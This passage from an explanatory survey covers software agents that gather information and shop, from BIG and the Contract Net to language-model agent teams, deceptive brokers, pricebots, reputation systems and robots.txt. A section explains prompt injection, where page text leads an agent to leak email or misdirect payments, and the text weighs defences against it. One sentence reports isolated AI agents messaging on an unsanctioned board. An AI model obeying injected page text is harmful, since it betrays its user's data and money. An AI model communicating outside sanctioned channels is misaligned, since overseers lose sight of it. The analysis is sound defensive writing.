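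BIG used extra time to find more products and read more about each one, but it was less good at keeping to the time limit. The scheduler could exceed the requested time by up to 10%, but nine of the ten 600-second searches took longer than that. BIG could not yet reschedule when a step overran.

BIG's confidence in its recommendation fell slightly as it read more. The confidence figure estimates the chance that the recommended product is the best of those BIG compared, and the best of three products is easier to identify than the best of eight. A user who took the figure as the chance of getting the best word processor on the market would trust the shortest search most.

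The user can also tell BIG how to use spare time. In one set of runs, when the user gave precision a weight of 10%, BIG found 33 products and compared 7 of them, using about two documents for each. At 90%, it found only 8 products and compared 3, but used seven documents for each.

Lesser and colleagues did not rigorously test whether the recommendations were good. They accepted any product that met the user's requirements or came closest to them. When BIG searched for database programs, it recommended FileMaker Pro in seven of ten runs, but in two it recommended a book about Microsoft Access. The book had the right keywords in its description and cost much less than any real database program.

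Lesser and colleagues assigned fees and quality ratings to eight websites, then ran a search for a Windows word processor ten times at each of five spending limits.

| Spending limit | Spent | Products found | Time used | Most frequent recommendation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 3 | 33 s | Lotus FastSite 2.0 (10 of 10 runs) | $99.00 |
| $1 | $0.80 | 22 | 414 s | Lotus Word Pro 97 (6 of 10) | $63.98 |
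| $3 | $2.80 | 22 | 470 s | Lotus Word Pro 97 (8 of 10) | $63.98 |
| $6 | $6.00 | 54 | 1,041 s | Word Pro 97 on CD (8 of 10) | $59.19 |
| $9 | $8.20 | 69.8 | 1,134 s | Word Pro 97 on CD (10 of 10) | $59.19 |

Lesser and colleagues conclude that the more a client spends on good information, the better the final choice, though they add that this cannot continue forever. The first 80 cents made the biggest difference. Without it, BIG found only three products and recommended FastSite, a tool for publishing documents on the web. The case for spending more than that is weaker. If the two versions of Word Pro were equivalent, a user who raised her limit from $1 to $6 spent $5.20 more on the search to save $4.79 on the program. The last $2.20 did not change the usual recommendation.

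The experiment also does not separate the effect of money from the effect of time. Because the researchers gave the ten-minute deadline little weight, the two most expensive searches took more than 17 minutes each. They may have found some of their extra products because of the additional time.

### Why a team is more than several searches at once

BIG could change its search in response to what it read. In one run, a review of Nisus Writer mentioned two possible competitors, "Mac Publishing" and WordPerfect. BIG postponed its next planned step to look up both. It found no evidence for the first and an academic edition of the second for $29.95. If two agents had divided this work, the one that read the review would have had to tell the other about WordPerfect.

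Oates, Nagendra Prasad and Lesser base their argument about teams on this dependence in *Cooperative Information Gathering*. The simplest way to search many sources is to send the same query to all of them and merge the results. They call this distributed processing, and it works well when the parts of the job are independent. But in many searches, one agent's finding changes what another should look for, which makes the search a kind of joint problem solving.

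In their example, three agents update a database about environmental work. Agent 1 looks for companies and universities in the field, Agent 2 for jobs, and Agent 3 for news. If the agents work separately, Agent 3 may have to search an entire news archive for anything about the environment. If Agent 1 passes on the names of the companies it finds, Agent 3 can search for those names, perhaps in an index of companies. This saves effort and gives more relevant results.

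The agents need to recognize several relations between their tasks. One task "enables" another if the second cannot start without its result, as when an agent has to locate a database before retrieving anything from it. It "facilitates" another if its result is helpful but not necessary, as the company names are for the news search. Two tasks "overlap" if they may produce the same information. For example, some news reports describe companies and some companies list news about themselves, so Agents 1 and 3 can avoid duplicating work by sharing what they have.

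These relations affect when agents search as well as what they search for. Agent 3 could wait for the names, do something else in the meantime, or start a general search and revise its plan when the names arrive. Agents' results may also conflict. If one agent finds a product's price in an old review and another finds a different price in the seller's database, the team has to decide which to believe, and the database is probably more recent.

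Communication also takes time away from searching, so Oates and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on only what is relevant to the others. Relevance is hard to judge because no agent sees the whole job. Some duplication may also use fewer resources than the messages needed to prevent it, and it helps when sources fail or contain errors. The argument is convincing for searches like the environmental one, but it rests on worked examples rather than a measured comparison with independent agents.

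### Bids and specialists

A team also needs a way to divide up its work. Davis and Smith describe experts who announce tasks and choose among volunteers. The Contract Net, a protocol that Smith developed for computers, works the same way. An agent with a task to assign, called the manager, announces a brief description of the task, who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. It awards the contract to one or more of the bidders, who report back when they have results. A contractor can also divide its task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself.

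For the news search, the announcement might require each bidder to state which archives it can reach and how soon it could start. An agent with access to a business archive could beat one with access only to general newspapers. Busy agents can choose not to bid, so the protocol also spreads the work, much as a broker's shared queue does.

Bidding is inefficient for small tasks. If twenty agents bid for a task that consists of one query, the manager has to handle twenty bids to assign it. A manager that already knows a suitable contractor can offer it the task directly. Bidding also only assigns tasks and doesn't share results between agents. If Agent 1 reports the company names it found to the manager, Agent 3 benefits only if the manager realizes that they matter to the news search and passes them on.

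Another solution is to give agents fixed specialities. In *Cooperative Intelligent Software Agents*, Zeng and Sycara (1995) describe PLEIADES, a group of ten agents at Carnegie Mellon University that helped with office work. Each information agent handled one source, such as the staff directory. Task agents did jobs such as arranging a schedule, and got the information they needed from the information agents. Several task agents could share one information agent, so nobody had to program access to the same directory twice.

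In their example, a visitor, Gio Wiederhold, wants to meet researchers who work on databases. The user gives the visitor's details to a task agent, the Visitor Hoster, which gets a list of suitable researchers from an agent that holds information about their interests. For each name, a second task agent, the Personnel Finder, queries three information agents at the same time for the researcher's rank, office, telephone number and email address, and resolves any conflicts among the replies. A scheduling agent then writes to the most senior researchers, normally eight for a full day, and arranges the meetings either directly with them or through their calendar programs.

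This team uses both patterns that Oates and colleagues distinguished. The three lookups for each person are independent and can run in parallel, but they cannot begin until another agent supplies the name. The user deals with only one of the eight agents, which is convenient but hides most of the process from her. Zeng and Sycara describe a working system but do not measure how often its schedules were right or how much time it saved.

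RETSINA, a general framework from the same university, developed this division further by separating interface agents, which deal with the user, from task and information agents. In WARREN, a share-portfolio system that used RETSINA, information agents collected material such as share prices and news, task agents analysed it, and an interface agent presented the results to the investor. These roles made it easy to add a source, because a new information agent could advertise to the matchmaker without any change to the other agents. But Lesser and colleagues point out that WARREN, unlike BIG, did not compare alternative ways of gathering information.

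### Teams of language-model agents

In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic describes a team in which a lead agent plans the research and gives separate questions to subagents, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then decides whether to ask for more, and a final agent adds the citations. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the leader and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. The team did especially well on broad requests, such as one for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. This task is easy to divide because an agent can usually look up one company's board without knowing another's.

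The team also used far more tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for. According to Anthropic, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team costs nearly four times as much as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from its larger budget rather than from cooperation. Anthropic advises using teams only for tasks valuable enough to cover the cost.

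Early versions of Anthropic's system did not match the amount of searching to the question. They started up to 50 subagents for simple questions, or kept looking for sources that did not exist. Anthropic responded by adding rules of thumb to the lead agent's instructions, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten subagents for complex research. These rules serve the same purpose as BIG's scheduler, but they do not calculate the value of the next query.

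Subagents also duplicated work. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. In the system Anthropic describes, subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent waited for a whole group to finish before continuing. Each round was therefore distributed processing, and one subagent's discovery could not redirect another's search until the next round. Anthropic considered tasks with many dependencies a poor fit for such teams, whereas Oates and colleagues had regarded these dependencies as the main reason for agents to cooperate.

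Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a more equal comparison between a single agent and several kinds of team. They tested 180 configurations on four sets of tasks, holding the tools, instructions and token budgets constant. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that communicated directly with one another did 9.2% better than a single agent, while a centrally coordinated team did only 0.2% better. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

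The browsing result gives some support to Oates and colleagues, since the team whose members could exchange findings did modestly better than the one that relied on a coordinator. The planning result shows that dependence between steps is not enough to make a team useful. Telling the news agent about a company saves it work, but when every step has to wait for the previous one, extra agents add messages without saving time.

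Communication also affected how mistakes spread. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of agents that never checked one another's work amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 in centrally coordinated teams. A coordinator can reject a bad result before it reaches the final answer, whereas a program that only merges results will include it.

Results from 2026 also suggest that much of the benefit of teams comes from having more room for working text. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that its model scored 60.6% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 78.4% as the leader of a "swarm" of subagents. But a single agent that cleared old material from its working text when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, achieving about four fifths of the improvement without a team. On the WideSearch tables, the swarm raised the model's score for individual cells from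 72.7% to 79.0%. The company, which was testing its own product, also reported that the swarm made searches up to 4.5 times faster. In the original WideSearch tests, a group of agents running o3 had done only slightly better than a single agent.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in records of agent teams at work and sorts them into three groups. In the first, roles or tasks were badly specified, so agents repeated steps or did not know when to stop. In the second, agents withheld information that another agent needed or ignored what another agent had told them. In the third, teams finished without properly checking the result. Most of the teams wrote software or solved mathematical problems, so the frequencies may differ for research. The second group closely matches the difficulty Oates and colleagues described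 of knowing what another agent needs to hear.

Designers who want independent searches may have the opposite problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board in July, at the time of the attack on Hugging Face.

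## When sellers, sources or brokers mislead the agent

The sources in VDIG's simulations could respond late or not at all, but they never returned false information. Most designers of middle-agents similarly assumed that providers would describe themselves truthfully and that the middle-agent would treat everyone alike. On the open internet, however, a shop earns money when an agent chooses it, and a broker may earn money by influencing the choice. Misleading an agent can also be more profitable than misleading a person, because one page that deceives a popular shopping agent reaches all its users.

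### What a broker can guarantee

A trustworthy broker can protect buyers and sellers from each other. *Roles for Electronic Brokers* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and Avery, 1995) gives five reasons to use one. A broker saves both sides the cost of searching, and it can keep their identities private. It can collect product information from people other than the seller. It can reduce the risk that one side breaks the agreement, and it can set prices so that haggling doesn't ruin a sale both sides want.

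A broker can reduce the risk of a broken agreement in three ways, all of which credit card companies use. It can publish how its clients behave or withdraw a seal of approval. If that is not enough, it can accept responsibility for the deals it arranges and police them itself. It can also insure its clients against bad behaviour.

All these measures have limits. Publicity deters only sellers who expect to trade again under the same name. Policing works only if the broker can establish what happened. Insurance costs money. If 2% of $100 purchases go wrong and the broker refunds them in full, it has to collect at least $2 per purchase. Insurance also covers only losses that the buyer notices, such as a parcel that never arrives, and she won't notice that her agent passed over a cheaper flight.

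Klusch and Sycara expected even more of a middle-agent, including a guarantee against any loss of data or revenue that its work caused. They also suggested tying each agent's name to the person who deployed it, so that someone would be responsible if the agent misbehaved.

Resnick and colleagues thought that software could be more trustworthy than a human go-between in delicate negotiations. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $90 and a seller will accept as little as $80. If the seller learned the buyer's limit, she would hold out for $90. A mediating program can compare the two limits and tell both parties that a deal is possible without revealing either limit. An independent auditor can check that the program reveals only what it should, which is harder to do with a person.

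The auditor also has to know that the broker is running the program she examined, much as the owner of a mobile agent has to trust its host. This kind of audit suits a short program with fixed rules, but if a language model mediated instead, nobody could tell from its code what it would reveal.

### How a broker can favour one side

Two airlines might offer equally good flights, one charging $200 and paying the broker nothing, the other charging $215 and paying a $10 commission. If the broker books the more expensive flight, it gains $10 and the traveller loses $15. She sees only the result, so she has no evidence that a cheaper flight existed. A matchmaker has less freedom, but it can still leave a provider off its list or put one near the bottom.

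Ownership can also bias recommendations. Resnick and colleagues imagined a film recommendation service owned by Disney. To prevent this, they proposed separating the companies that recommend films from those that supply them and those that transmit them to people's homes. They feared that a company with power in one of these markets would extend it to another, as De Beers had used its control of diamond production to control distribution.

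They considered one argument against separating the recommender from the supplier. If both were monopolies, each would add its own markup, and customers could pay more than they would to a single combined monopoly. But they thought it unlikely that both markets would become monopolies. They also argued that a government could easily permit mergers later, whereas breaking up merged companies would be disruptive.

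An independent recommender avoids the bias that comes from being owned by a seller, but it can still be biased by commissions from a studio. Resnick and colleagues also wanted brokers to be free to charge for their services, even for finding free information. A broker that lives on users' fees has less need of sellers' money, though it could still take both. A suspicious user could subscribe to several services, as a patient might get a second opinion.

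### False advertisements and test queries

A provider can exaggerate with little effort. Zacharia and Maes (2000) point out in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms* that bidders in online auctions cannot examine the goods, so sellers can easily misrepresent their condition. False claims also put pressure on honest providers. The stock-price agent that truthfully advertised a reliability of 0.89 would lose business to one that falsely claimed 0.99, unless it exaggerated too.

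A middle-agent can check such claims by sending queries to which it already knows the answers. ILA used the same method to learn what a directory contained. Suppose a provider claims to answer 95% of queries correctly but manages only 70%, and a matchmaker lists it only if it gets at least 18 of 20 test queries right. If each answer is independent of the others, the provider has a 3.5% chance of passing, while one that really is right 95% of the time has a 92% chance.

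The tests take time and may cost money. At $2 a query, 20 queries cost $40 per provider, and the matchmaker has to repeat the tests because providers change. It can also test only questions with known answers, which excludes much of what people want to find out. Most seriously, a provider may recognize the auditor and answer its queries more carefully than anyone else's. The auditor therefore has to make its queries look ordinary and send them from addresses the provider does not know.

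A requester can audit a broker by sending the same request to a second broker or directly to a provider. One worse price proves little, because prices change from minute to minute. If the broker's results are repeatedly worse, and the difference always benefits the same provider, the requester has much better evidence that the broker is steering requests to that provider.

### Prices designed to defeat comparison

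A seller can defeat a price comparison without stating anything false. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied small firms that sold computer parts through Pricewatch, a website that listed sellers from lowest to highest price. They recorded its prices for memory modules every hour from May 2000 to May 2001 and obtained sales and cost figures from a company that ran two of the shops.

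Pricewatch at first sorted offers by item price alone, so some firms listed a module at $1 and added a $40 shipping fee at checkout. Pricewatch then required every firm to offer standard shipping for no more than $11 and added a column for the fee. Some firms left the column blank or gave a range, and one gave standard orders such low priority that they might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later sorted offers by the price including standard shipping. This seemed to work, but customers who wanted faster delivery still had to search each shop by hand. One shop charged $45.96 extra for next-day delivery, which cost the shop only about $20 more.

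Other firms offered no warranty and kept 20% of the price when a customer returned a product. Some made the advertised price very hard to find on their own sites, or honoured it only by telephone. Programs that collected prices automatically may have been even easier to fool. When Ellison and Ellison searched Yahoo's shopping service for a memory module in 2001, the five cheapest results were listed at a price of zero. The shops had found a way to make Yahoo's program misread their pages. A person who visited those pages could easily see the real prices, which were 50% to 100% higher than those on Pricewatch.

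The most popular tactic was to advertise a poor product at a low price and then persuade the customer to buy a better one. The company that supplied the figures sold modules in three qualities, and it competed for a place near the top of Pricewatch's list only with the lowest. The table shows the results for one type of module.

| Quality of module | Change in sales when the cheapest module fell from first to seventh place | Average markup, as a share of the sale price |
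|---|---|---|
| Low | −83% | −0.7% |
| Medium | −66% | 17.3% |
| High | −51% | 27.3% |

The company lost a little on each low-quality module, but the module's position in the list brought in customers for the better ones. The estimates hold the shop's own prices constant, so they also give an idea of how much a dishonest broker could charge for a place at the top.

Demand for the cheapest modules was extremely sensitive to price. Economists measure this as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1% rise in price. Ellison and Ellison's estimates for the four types of module ranged from −17 to −33, so raising the price by 1% would cost a shop roughly a sixth to a third of its sales. With customers like these, a standard formula predicts very small profits:

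markup = 1 ÷ elasticity (ignoring the minus sign)

For the modules in the table, the elasticity across all three qualities was −23.9, which implies a markup of 4.2%, but the actual markup was 7.7%. Ellison and Ellison argue that the difference arises because a shop that cuts the price of its worst module attracts mainly people who will not pay for a better one. On days when one of the company's shops was first in a list for larger modules, 63% of the modules it sold were low-quality, compared with 35% when it was tenth. These customers are less profitable, so all the shops have less reason to cut prices. Taking this into account doubles the predicted markup to about 8.3%, close to the actual figure.

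Across all four types, the company kept about $12 of every $100 in sales, while the simple formula predicts $3 to $6. These figures come from one company's ordinary sales, not an experiment, and nobody knows how sensitive to price customers would have been if every shop had described its products clearly. But the study shows that a comparison service can make prices fiercely competitive for the one thing it compares while shops earn their profits on other things.

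Honest shops had trouble avoiding these tactics, because a shop that offered a decent module on reasonable terms at a fair price would have appeared below dozens of cheaper offers. An agent could help by comparing the whole deal. *Agent-mediated electronic commerce* (Guttman, Moukas and Maes, 1998) describes Tete-a-Tete, a shopping system that negotiated over warranties, delivery times and return policies as well as price. This works only for the terms that the agent is designed to check, and the history of Pricewatch's shipping rules suggests that sellers will look for terms it doesn't check.

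Some shops also had a fair reason to dislike comparisons. Guttman and colleagues report that the music shops that blocked BargainFinder did so partly because it ignored the extra services on their sites. The same number of little-known shops asked to be included.

### When sellers use pricing agents

A comparison agent can save money even on a cheap product. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, checked the price of a Harry Potter book at three large online bookshops and found it for $8.97, $8.98 and $8.98. A comparison service took about 20 seconds to find it elsewhere for $8.47. But sellers can automate too, and Books.com already had a program that looked up the prices at those three shops and charged slightly less than the lowest.

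Greenwald and Kephart (1999), in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, simulated what might happen if every seller did this. Their model has five sellers of an identical product and 1,000 buyers. The product costs each seller $50, and no buyer will pay more than $100. A quarter of the buyers choose a seller at random, and the rest use a comparison agent and buy from the cheapest. The cheapest seller therefore gets an average of 80 out of every 100 purchases, and each of the others gets 5.

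Each seller's program knows how the buyers behave and what its rivals charge. It picks the price that will earn most if nobody else changes theirs. One cycle goes as follows:

1. All the sellers charge about $100. One drops to $99.80, becomes the cheapest and earns 80 × $49.80, or $3,984, per 100 purchases. The others earn 5 × $50, or $250.
2. The next seller to revise its price undercuts the first by 20 cents and takes its customers. The sellers continue in this way, and after well over 200 small cuts the price is close to $53.
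3. At $53.13, the cheapest seller earns only 80 × $3.13, or about $250. A seller can earn the same by charging $100 to the 5 buyers who don't compare prices, so further undercutting is pointless. The next seller to revise its price goes back up to $100.
4. The others follow, until only the cheapest still charges about $53. Its program then works out that it can raise its price to $99.80 and remain the cheapest, and the cycle begins again.

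The lowest price worth charging follows from the same comparison. If *c* is the cost, *v* the most that buyers will pay, *S* the number of sellers, *a* the share of buyers who choose at random and *b* the share who compare prices, it is:

c + a(v − c) ÷ (a + bS)

In this example, the price can fall to 50 + (0.25 × 50) ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 5), or about $53.13. It can fall further if more buyers compare prices.

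A comparison agent always finds the cheapest seller in this market, but its user may pay from $53 to almost $100, depending on when she buys. An agent that recognized the cycle could wait for the end of a price war. If many agents waited, though, the sellers would face different demand and might change their behaviour.

Greenwald and Kephart also tried a much simpler pricing program, which needs no information about buyers or rivals. It changes its price in small steps, continuing in the same direction while its profit rises and reversing when its profit falls. They compared both programs with one that sets prices at random, using probabilities derived from game theory for this market.

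| How all five sellers set prices | Average profit per seller, per 100 purchases |
|---|---|
| At random, according to game theory | $255 |
| By undercutting rivals | $515 |
| By trial and error | $841 |
| All fixed at $100, for comparison | $1,000 |

The trial-and-error programs' prices drifted towards $100 and mostly stayed near it. Small price wars broke out, usually between two sellers, but soon ended. Greenwald and Kephart call the result tacit collusion, and they considered it legal because the programs never communicated. That was the opinion of two computer scientists in 1999, not a court ruling. This is the worst case for the buyer, because her agent can truthfully report the lowest price and still save her almost nothing.

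The model is very simple, with identical sellers and buyers whose habits never change. Kephart and colleagues found the same repeated price wars in a second model, where only half the buyers compared every price and buyers differed in how much they would pay. Neither model shows how often real markets behave like this.

### Reputation scores and their weak points

Reputation scores let buyers use one another's experience. Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had buying and selling agents that negotiated for their owners. After each deal, each side could rate how well the other had kept to it. Owners could then set a minimum score and have their agents refuse to deal with anyone below it.

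A seller's score depends on how the site combines the ratings. Zacharia and Maes describe two methods from the auction sites of the time. On eBay, each rating was +1, 0 or −1, and a seller's score was the sum over the last six months. OnSale averaged all the ratings a seller had ever received. If one seller has 100 good ratings and 10 bad ones, and another has 20 good ratings and no bad ones, their sums are 90 and 20, which puts the busier seller far ahead. Their averages are 0.82 and 1, which puts the more reliable seller ahead, although she has fewer ratings.

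Both methods also count a small sale as much as a large one. A seller could earn 50 good ratings by selling $5 books honestly, then cheat a customer out of $1,000. Under eBay's method, his score would drop from 50 to 49.

A dishonest seller can also abandon a bad score by opening a new account. Newcomers to eBay started at zero, so anyone with a negative score could improve it by returning under another name. OnSale required bidders to register a credit card, but one person can have several cards. Zacharia and Maes, who designed Sporas to improve on existing reputation systems, therefore required that a score could fall but never below a newcomer's, which removes the incentive to start again.

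Buyers cannot tell an honest newcomer from a cheat who has lost all his reputation. They will distrust both, so the newcomer has to accept worse deals until she has built up a record. A site can reduce this problem by verifying its users' identities while letting them trade under pseudonyms, which Amazon and eBay had both begun to offer. It could also let newcomers buy a higher starting score, though a cheat could buy one too if he expected to make more than it cost.

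People may also provide too few ratings. Resnick and colleagues give the example of two people deciding whether to read the same message, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Reading a good message is worth 10 to either of them, and reading a bad one wastes time worth 12. Whoever reads first has an expected gain of (10 − 12) ÷ 2 = −1. The other can wait for the first reader's rating and read the message only if it is good, so their expected gain is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Together they would gain 4, but each prefers to wait, so neither reads it. If the one who waits paid the first reader 2, both would benefit.

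A broker could collect such payments, but setting them fairly is hard. Suppose a rating costs 7 to produce and is worth 3 to one person and 5 to another. It is worth producing because its total value is 8. But if both must pay the same price and neither may pay more than the rating is worth to them, the broker can charge each only 3, which leaves it 1 short. It has to charge them different prices or find the money elsewhere. Sellers might gladly provide it, but then the raters would have a conflict of interest.

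Resnick and colleagues describe GroupLens, a system in which people rated messages on computer bulletin boards from 1 to 5. To predict whether a reader would like a message, GroupLens gave more weight to ratings from people who had agreed with her in the past. This limits the influence of any one rater. But a reader on a large network cannot examine all the raters herself, so she has to trust how the program weights them.

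### When language models do the buying

Language-model agents can read the conditions that sellers once hid from price-comparison programs, and they can ask about anything the page leaves out. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested such agents in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft, with some agents representing customers and others representing competing businesses. The researchers invented all the data, which covered Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

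In one example, a customer wants a restaurant that serves empanadas and agua fresca, a fruit drink, and has free parking. At the start, her agent doesn't know which restaurants are suitable, and the restaurants don't know her budget or preferences. Her agent searches the market's catalogue and asks several restaurants about their menus and parking. The restaurants' agents reply and propose orders with prices. Her agent then accepts a proposal and pays.

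The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search worked ideally, and their results became much worse as the market grew. All the models also favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. Suppose an agent receives three equally good proposals and is ten times as likely to choose the first as either of the others. It will choose the first 83% of the time, or 94% if it is thirty times as likely.

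This gives businesses a reason to invest in faster replies instead of better food. It also gives power to the market's operator, who could steer customers by delivering one restaurant's messages slightly earlier, without changing the wording or price of any offer. An agent could wait for a deadline, shuffle the proposals and compare them several times in different orders. That would remove the reward for speed, but it would take longer, and the agent might still favour whichever proposal it read first.

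Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could manipulate the customers' agents and found weaknesses across models. The experiments used 2025 models and an invented market, so the figures may not apply to newer agents or real shops. The market's design probably matters as well as the model, because the agents did much better when the search returned suitable businesses.

### Text addressed to the agent

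A web page can also contain text meant for the agent and not for its user. A language-model agent receives both its user's request and the pages it visits as text, so it may mistake a sentence on a page for an instruction and follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. ShopBot was not vulnerable to it, because it only looked for prices and product details and could not follow instructions in prose. The shops that fooled Yahoo's program could make it misread a price but could not give it a new task.

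The harm can go beyond a bad purchase. An agent that can read its user's email or spend her money might be misled into disclosing a message or paying the wrong person. The misleading text can also come from strangers rather than the shop, since many pages include reviews and comments.

Developers can train a model to treat web pages as information rather than orders, and they can use a second program to look for suspicious text. Both methods depend on recognizing the attack, so neither can guarantee that the agent will resist a new one. A more dependable safeguard is to limit what the agent can do even if it is misled. For example, a separate program can refuse payments above $200 or to shops the user has not approved. Similarly, an agent that only compares prices does not need access to the user's email.

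Like the strict rules in Weld and Etzioni's planner, these limits don't rely on the agent's judgment, but they cannot ensure that it chooses well. A page could still lead the agent to buy a worse product from an approved shop for $190, and the payment program would allow the purchase.

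## What website owners may refuse

Shop owners who dislike an agent can refuse to serve it instead of misleading it. Some have refused agents since the first comparison agents appeared.

The disagreement is partly about who pays for the agent's work. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent to compare the price of one product at twelve shops. The shops answer 12,000 requests and make at most 1,000 sales, so at least 11,000 requests lead to no sale. If the same people had searched by hand and each stopped after three shops, the shops would have answered only 3,000 requests. The agents save their users time, but the shops pay for the extra computing. The shops also lose the chance to show those users advertisements and other products, because the agent takes only the price from each page.

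### A file that asks crawlers to stay away

Website owners had a similar complaint about crawlers, the programs that follow links from page to page to build a search index. In 1994 crawlers were overwhelming Martijn Koster's site, which led him to devise a file of rules for them, according to Illyes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines adopted the idea voluntarily. It became a proposed internet standard, RFC 9309, only in 2022, when Koster, Illyes and colleagues set out the rules formally in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*.

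The owner puts a text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. An airline's file might contain three lines:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /fares/
Allow: /fares/help
```

The asterisk means the rules apply to every crawler. The second line is a request to avoid any address on the site that begins with /fares/, such as /fares/seattle-boston. The second and third lines both match /fares/help, but the third takes priority because its match is longer, so a crawler may fetch the help page. No rule matches /about, so that page is open too. An owner can also write rules for a specific crawler by name, which it then follows instead of the general ones.

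If a site has no such file, a crawler may visit everything. If the server fails when the crawler requests the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. The crawler should also fetch a fresh copy of the file at least once a day.

However, a robots.txt file cannot stop anyone. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" its rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". An owner who wants to keep visitors out needs a password or another barrier. Listing a private page in the file may attract visitors, because anyone can read it.

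### From BargainFinder to eBay

BargainFinder, which Andersen Consulting put on the web in 1995, was one of the first agents that shops refused. Crowston and MacInnes explain in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices* that the agent took the title and artist of a music CD and fetched its price from several online shops.

Whether a shop gained by blocking BargainFinder depended on how its prices compared with those of other shops. If one shop had been cheapest for every CD, all the others would have lost customers to it. But if different shops were cheapest for different CDs, most of them could have gained some sales from the comparison. Blocking hurt users in either case, because the lowest price BargainFinder listed might not be the lowest available.

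The shops could block BargainFinder without going to court. eBay also tried to block Bidder's Edge, a company that let people search more than 100 auction sites at once, but this was not enough. In early 1999 eBay had allowed Bidder's Edge to crawl its site for 90 days while they negotiated a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a user ran a search, which would have reduced the load. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the site continually and keep its own copy of the listings, so that it could answer faster and follow auctions as they changed.

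The talks failed. eBay blocked 169 of the internet addresses that it believed Bidder's Edge was using, and Bidder's Edge continued through intermediary computers, called proxies, that hid where its requests came from. It sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. The two companies disagreed over what share of eBay's traffic this was:

| Measure, October and November 1999 | eBay's figure | Bidder's Edge's figure |
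|---|---|---|
| Share of requests, at most | 1.53% | 1.11% |
| Share of data transferred, at most | 1.10% | 0.70% |

eBay sued in a federal court in California, relying among other things on trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. In its decision in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (May 2000), the court held that eBay was likely to win on this claim. Its servers were private property even though the public could visit them, and Bidder's Edge was using part of their capacity without permission. The court accepted that one crawler did little harm. But if it allowed this one, others would follow, and together they might slow the site or crash it.

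The court therefore issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a full trial. It barred Bidder's Edge from using automated programs to copy eBay's auction database without permission. Bidder's Edge could still use information obtained in other ways, but nobody could compile millions of listings by hand. The company closed in early 2001, and the two sides settled before an appeals court ruled.

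In 2003, the California Supreme Court narrowed the trespass theory in *Intel v. Hamidi*. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. The court ruled four to three that this was not trespass, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. Unwelcome content and the time employees spent reading it did not count as harm to the computers. The court did not reject the eBay decision but read it as a case about a real threat to eBay's servers.

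A site owner in California who relies on this claim must therefore show actual or threatened harm to the system, not just unwanted use. This requirement favours an agent that makes a few requests for one person, but it gives much less protection to a service that sends millions of requests or that thousands of others would copy.

### Who obeys the file now

RFC 9309 defines crawlers as "automated clients", which could include an agent that checks one fare for one traveller. But its example is a search engine's crawler, and the inconvenience it mentions is that crawlers may visit an entire site. The traveller's agent visits a few pages at her request, much as her browser does. The rules cannot express this difference either. A site owner can name a particular agent but cannot write a rule that admits agents whose users intend to buy.

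Companies differ on whether website owners can use robots.txt to refuse visits that a program makes at a user's request. According to Google's documentation, its programs generally ignore the file for such visits. Anthropic lets owners use it to block Claude's visits on behalf of users.

Not all crawlers obey robots.txt, though nobody disputes that it applies to them. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the file on their university's websites and observed 130 self-identified bots over 40 days. The bots complied less often when the rules were stricter, and some kinds, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file at all. These results come from one institution and are most reliable for bots that gave their names. Bots that hide their names are probably less likely to obey.

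TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI developers for access, reported that the share of AI bots' visits that ignored a site's robots.txt file rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 12.9% in early 2025. Part of the increase may come from more owners forbidding crawlers, since a crawler that never reads the file will then break more rules without changing its behaviour. TollBit also benefits when publishers lose confidence in voluntary rules.

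In August 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, published a test of Perplexity, a company that answers questions using web searches. Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to disallow all crawlers. It then asked Perplexity's service about the sites and got detailed answers. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, it saw further requests from a program identifying itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same kind of test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

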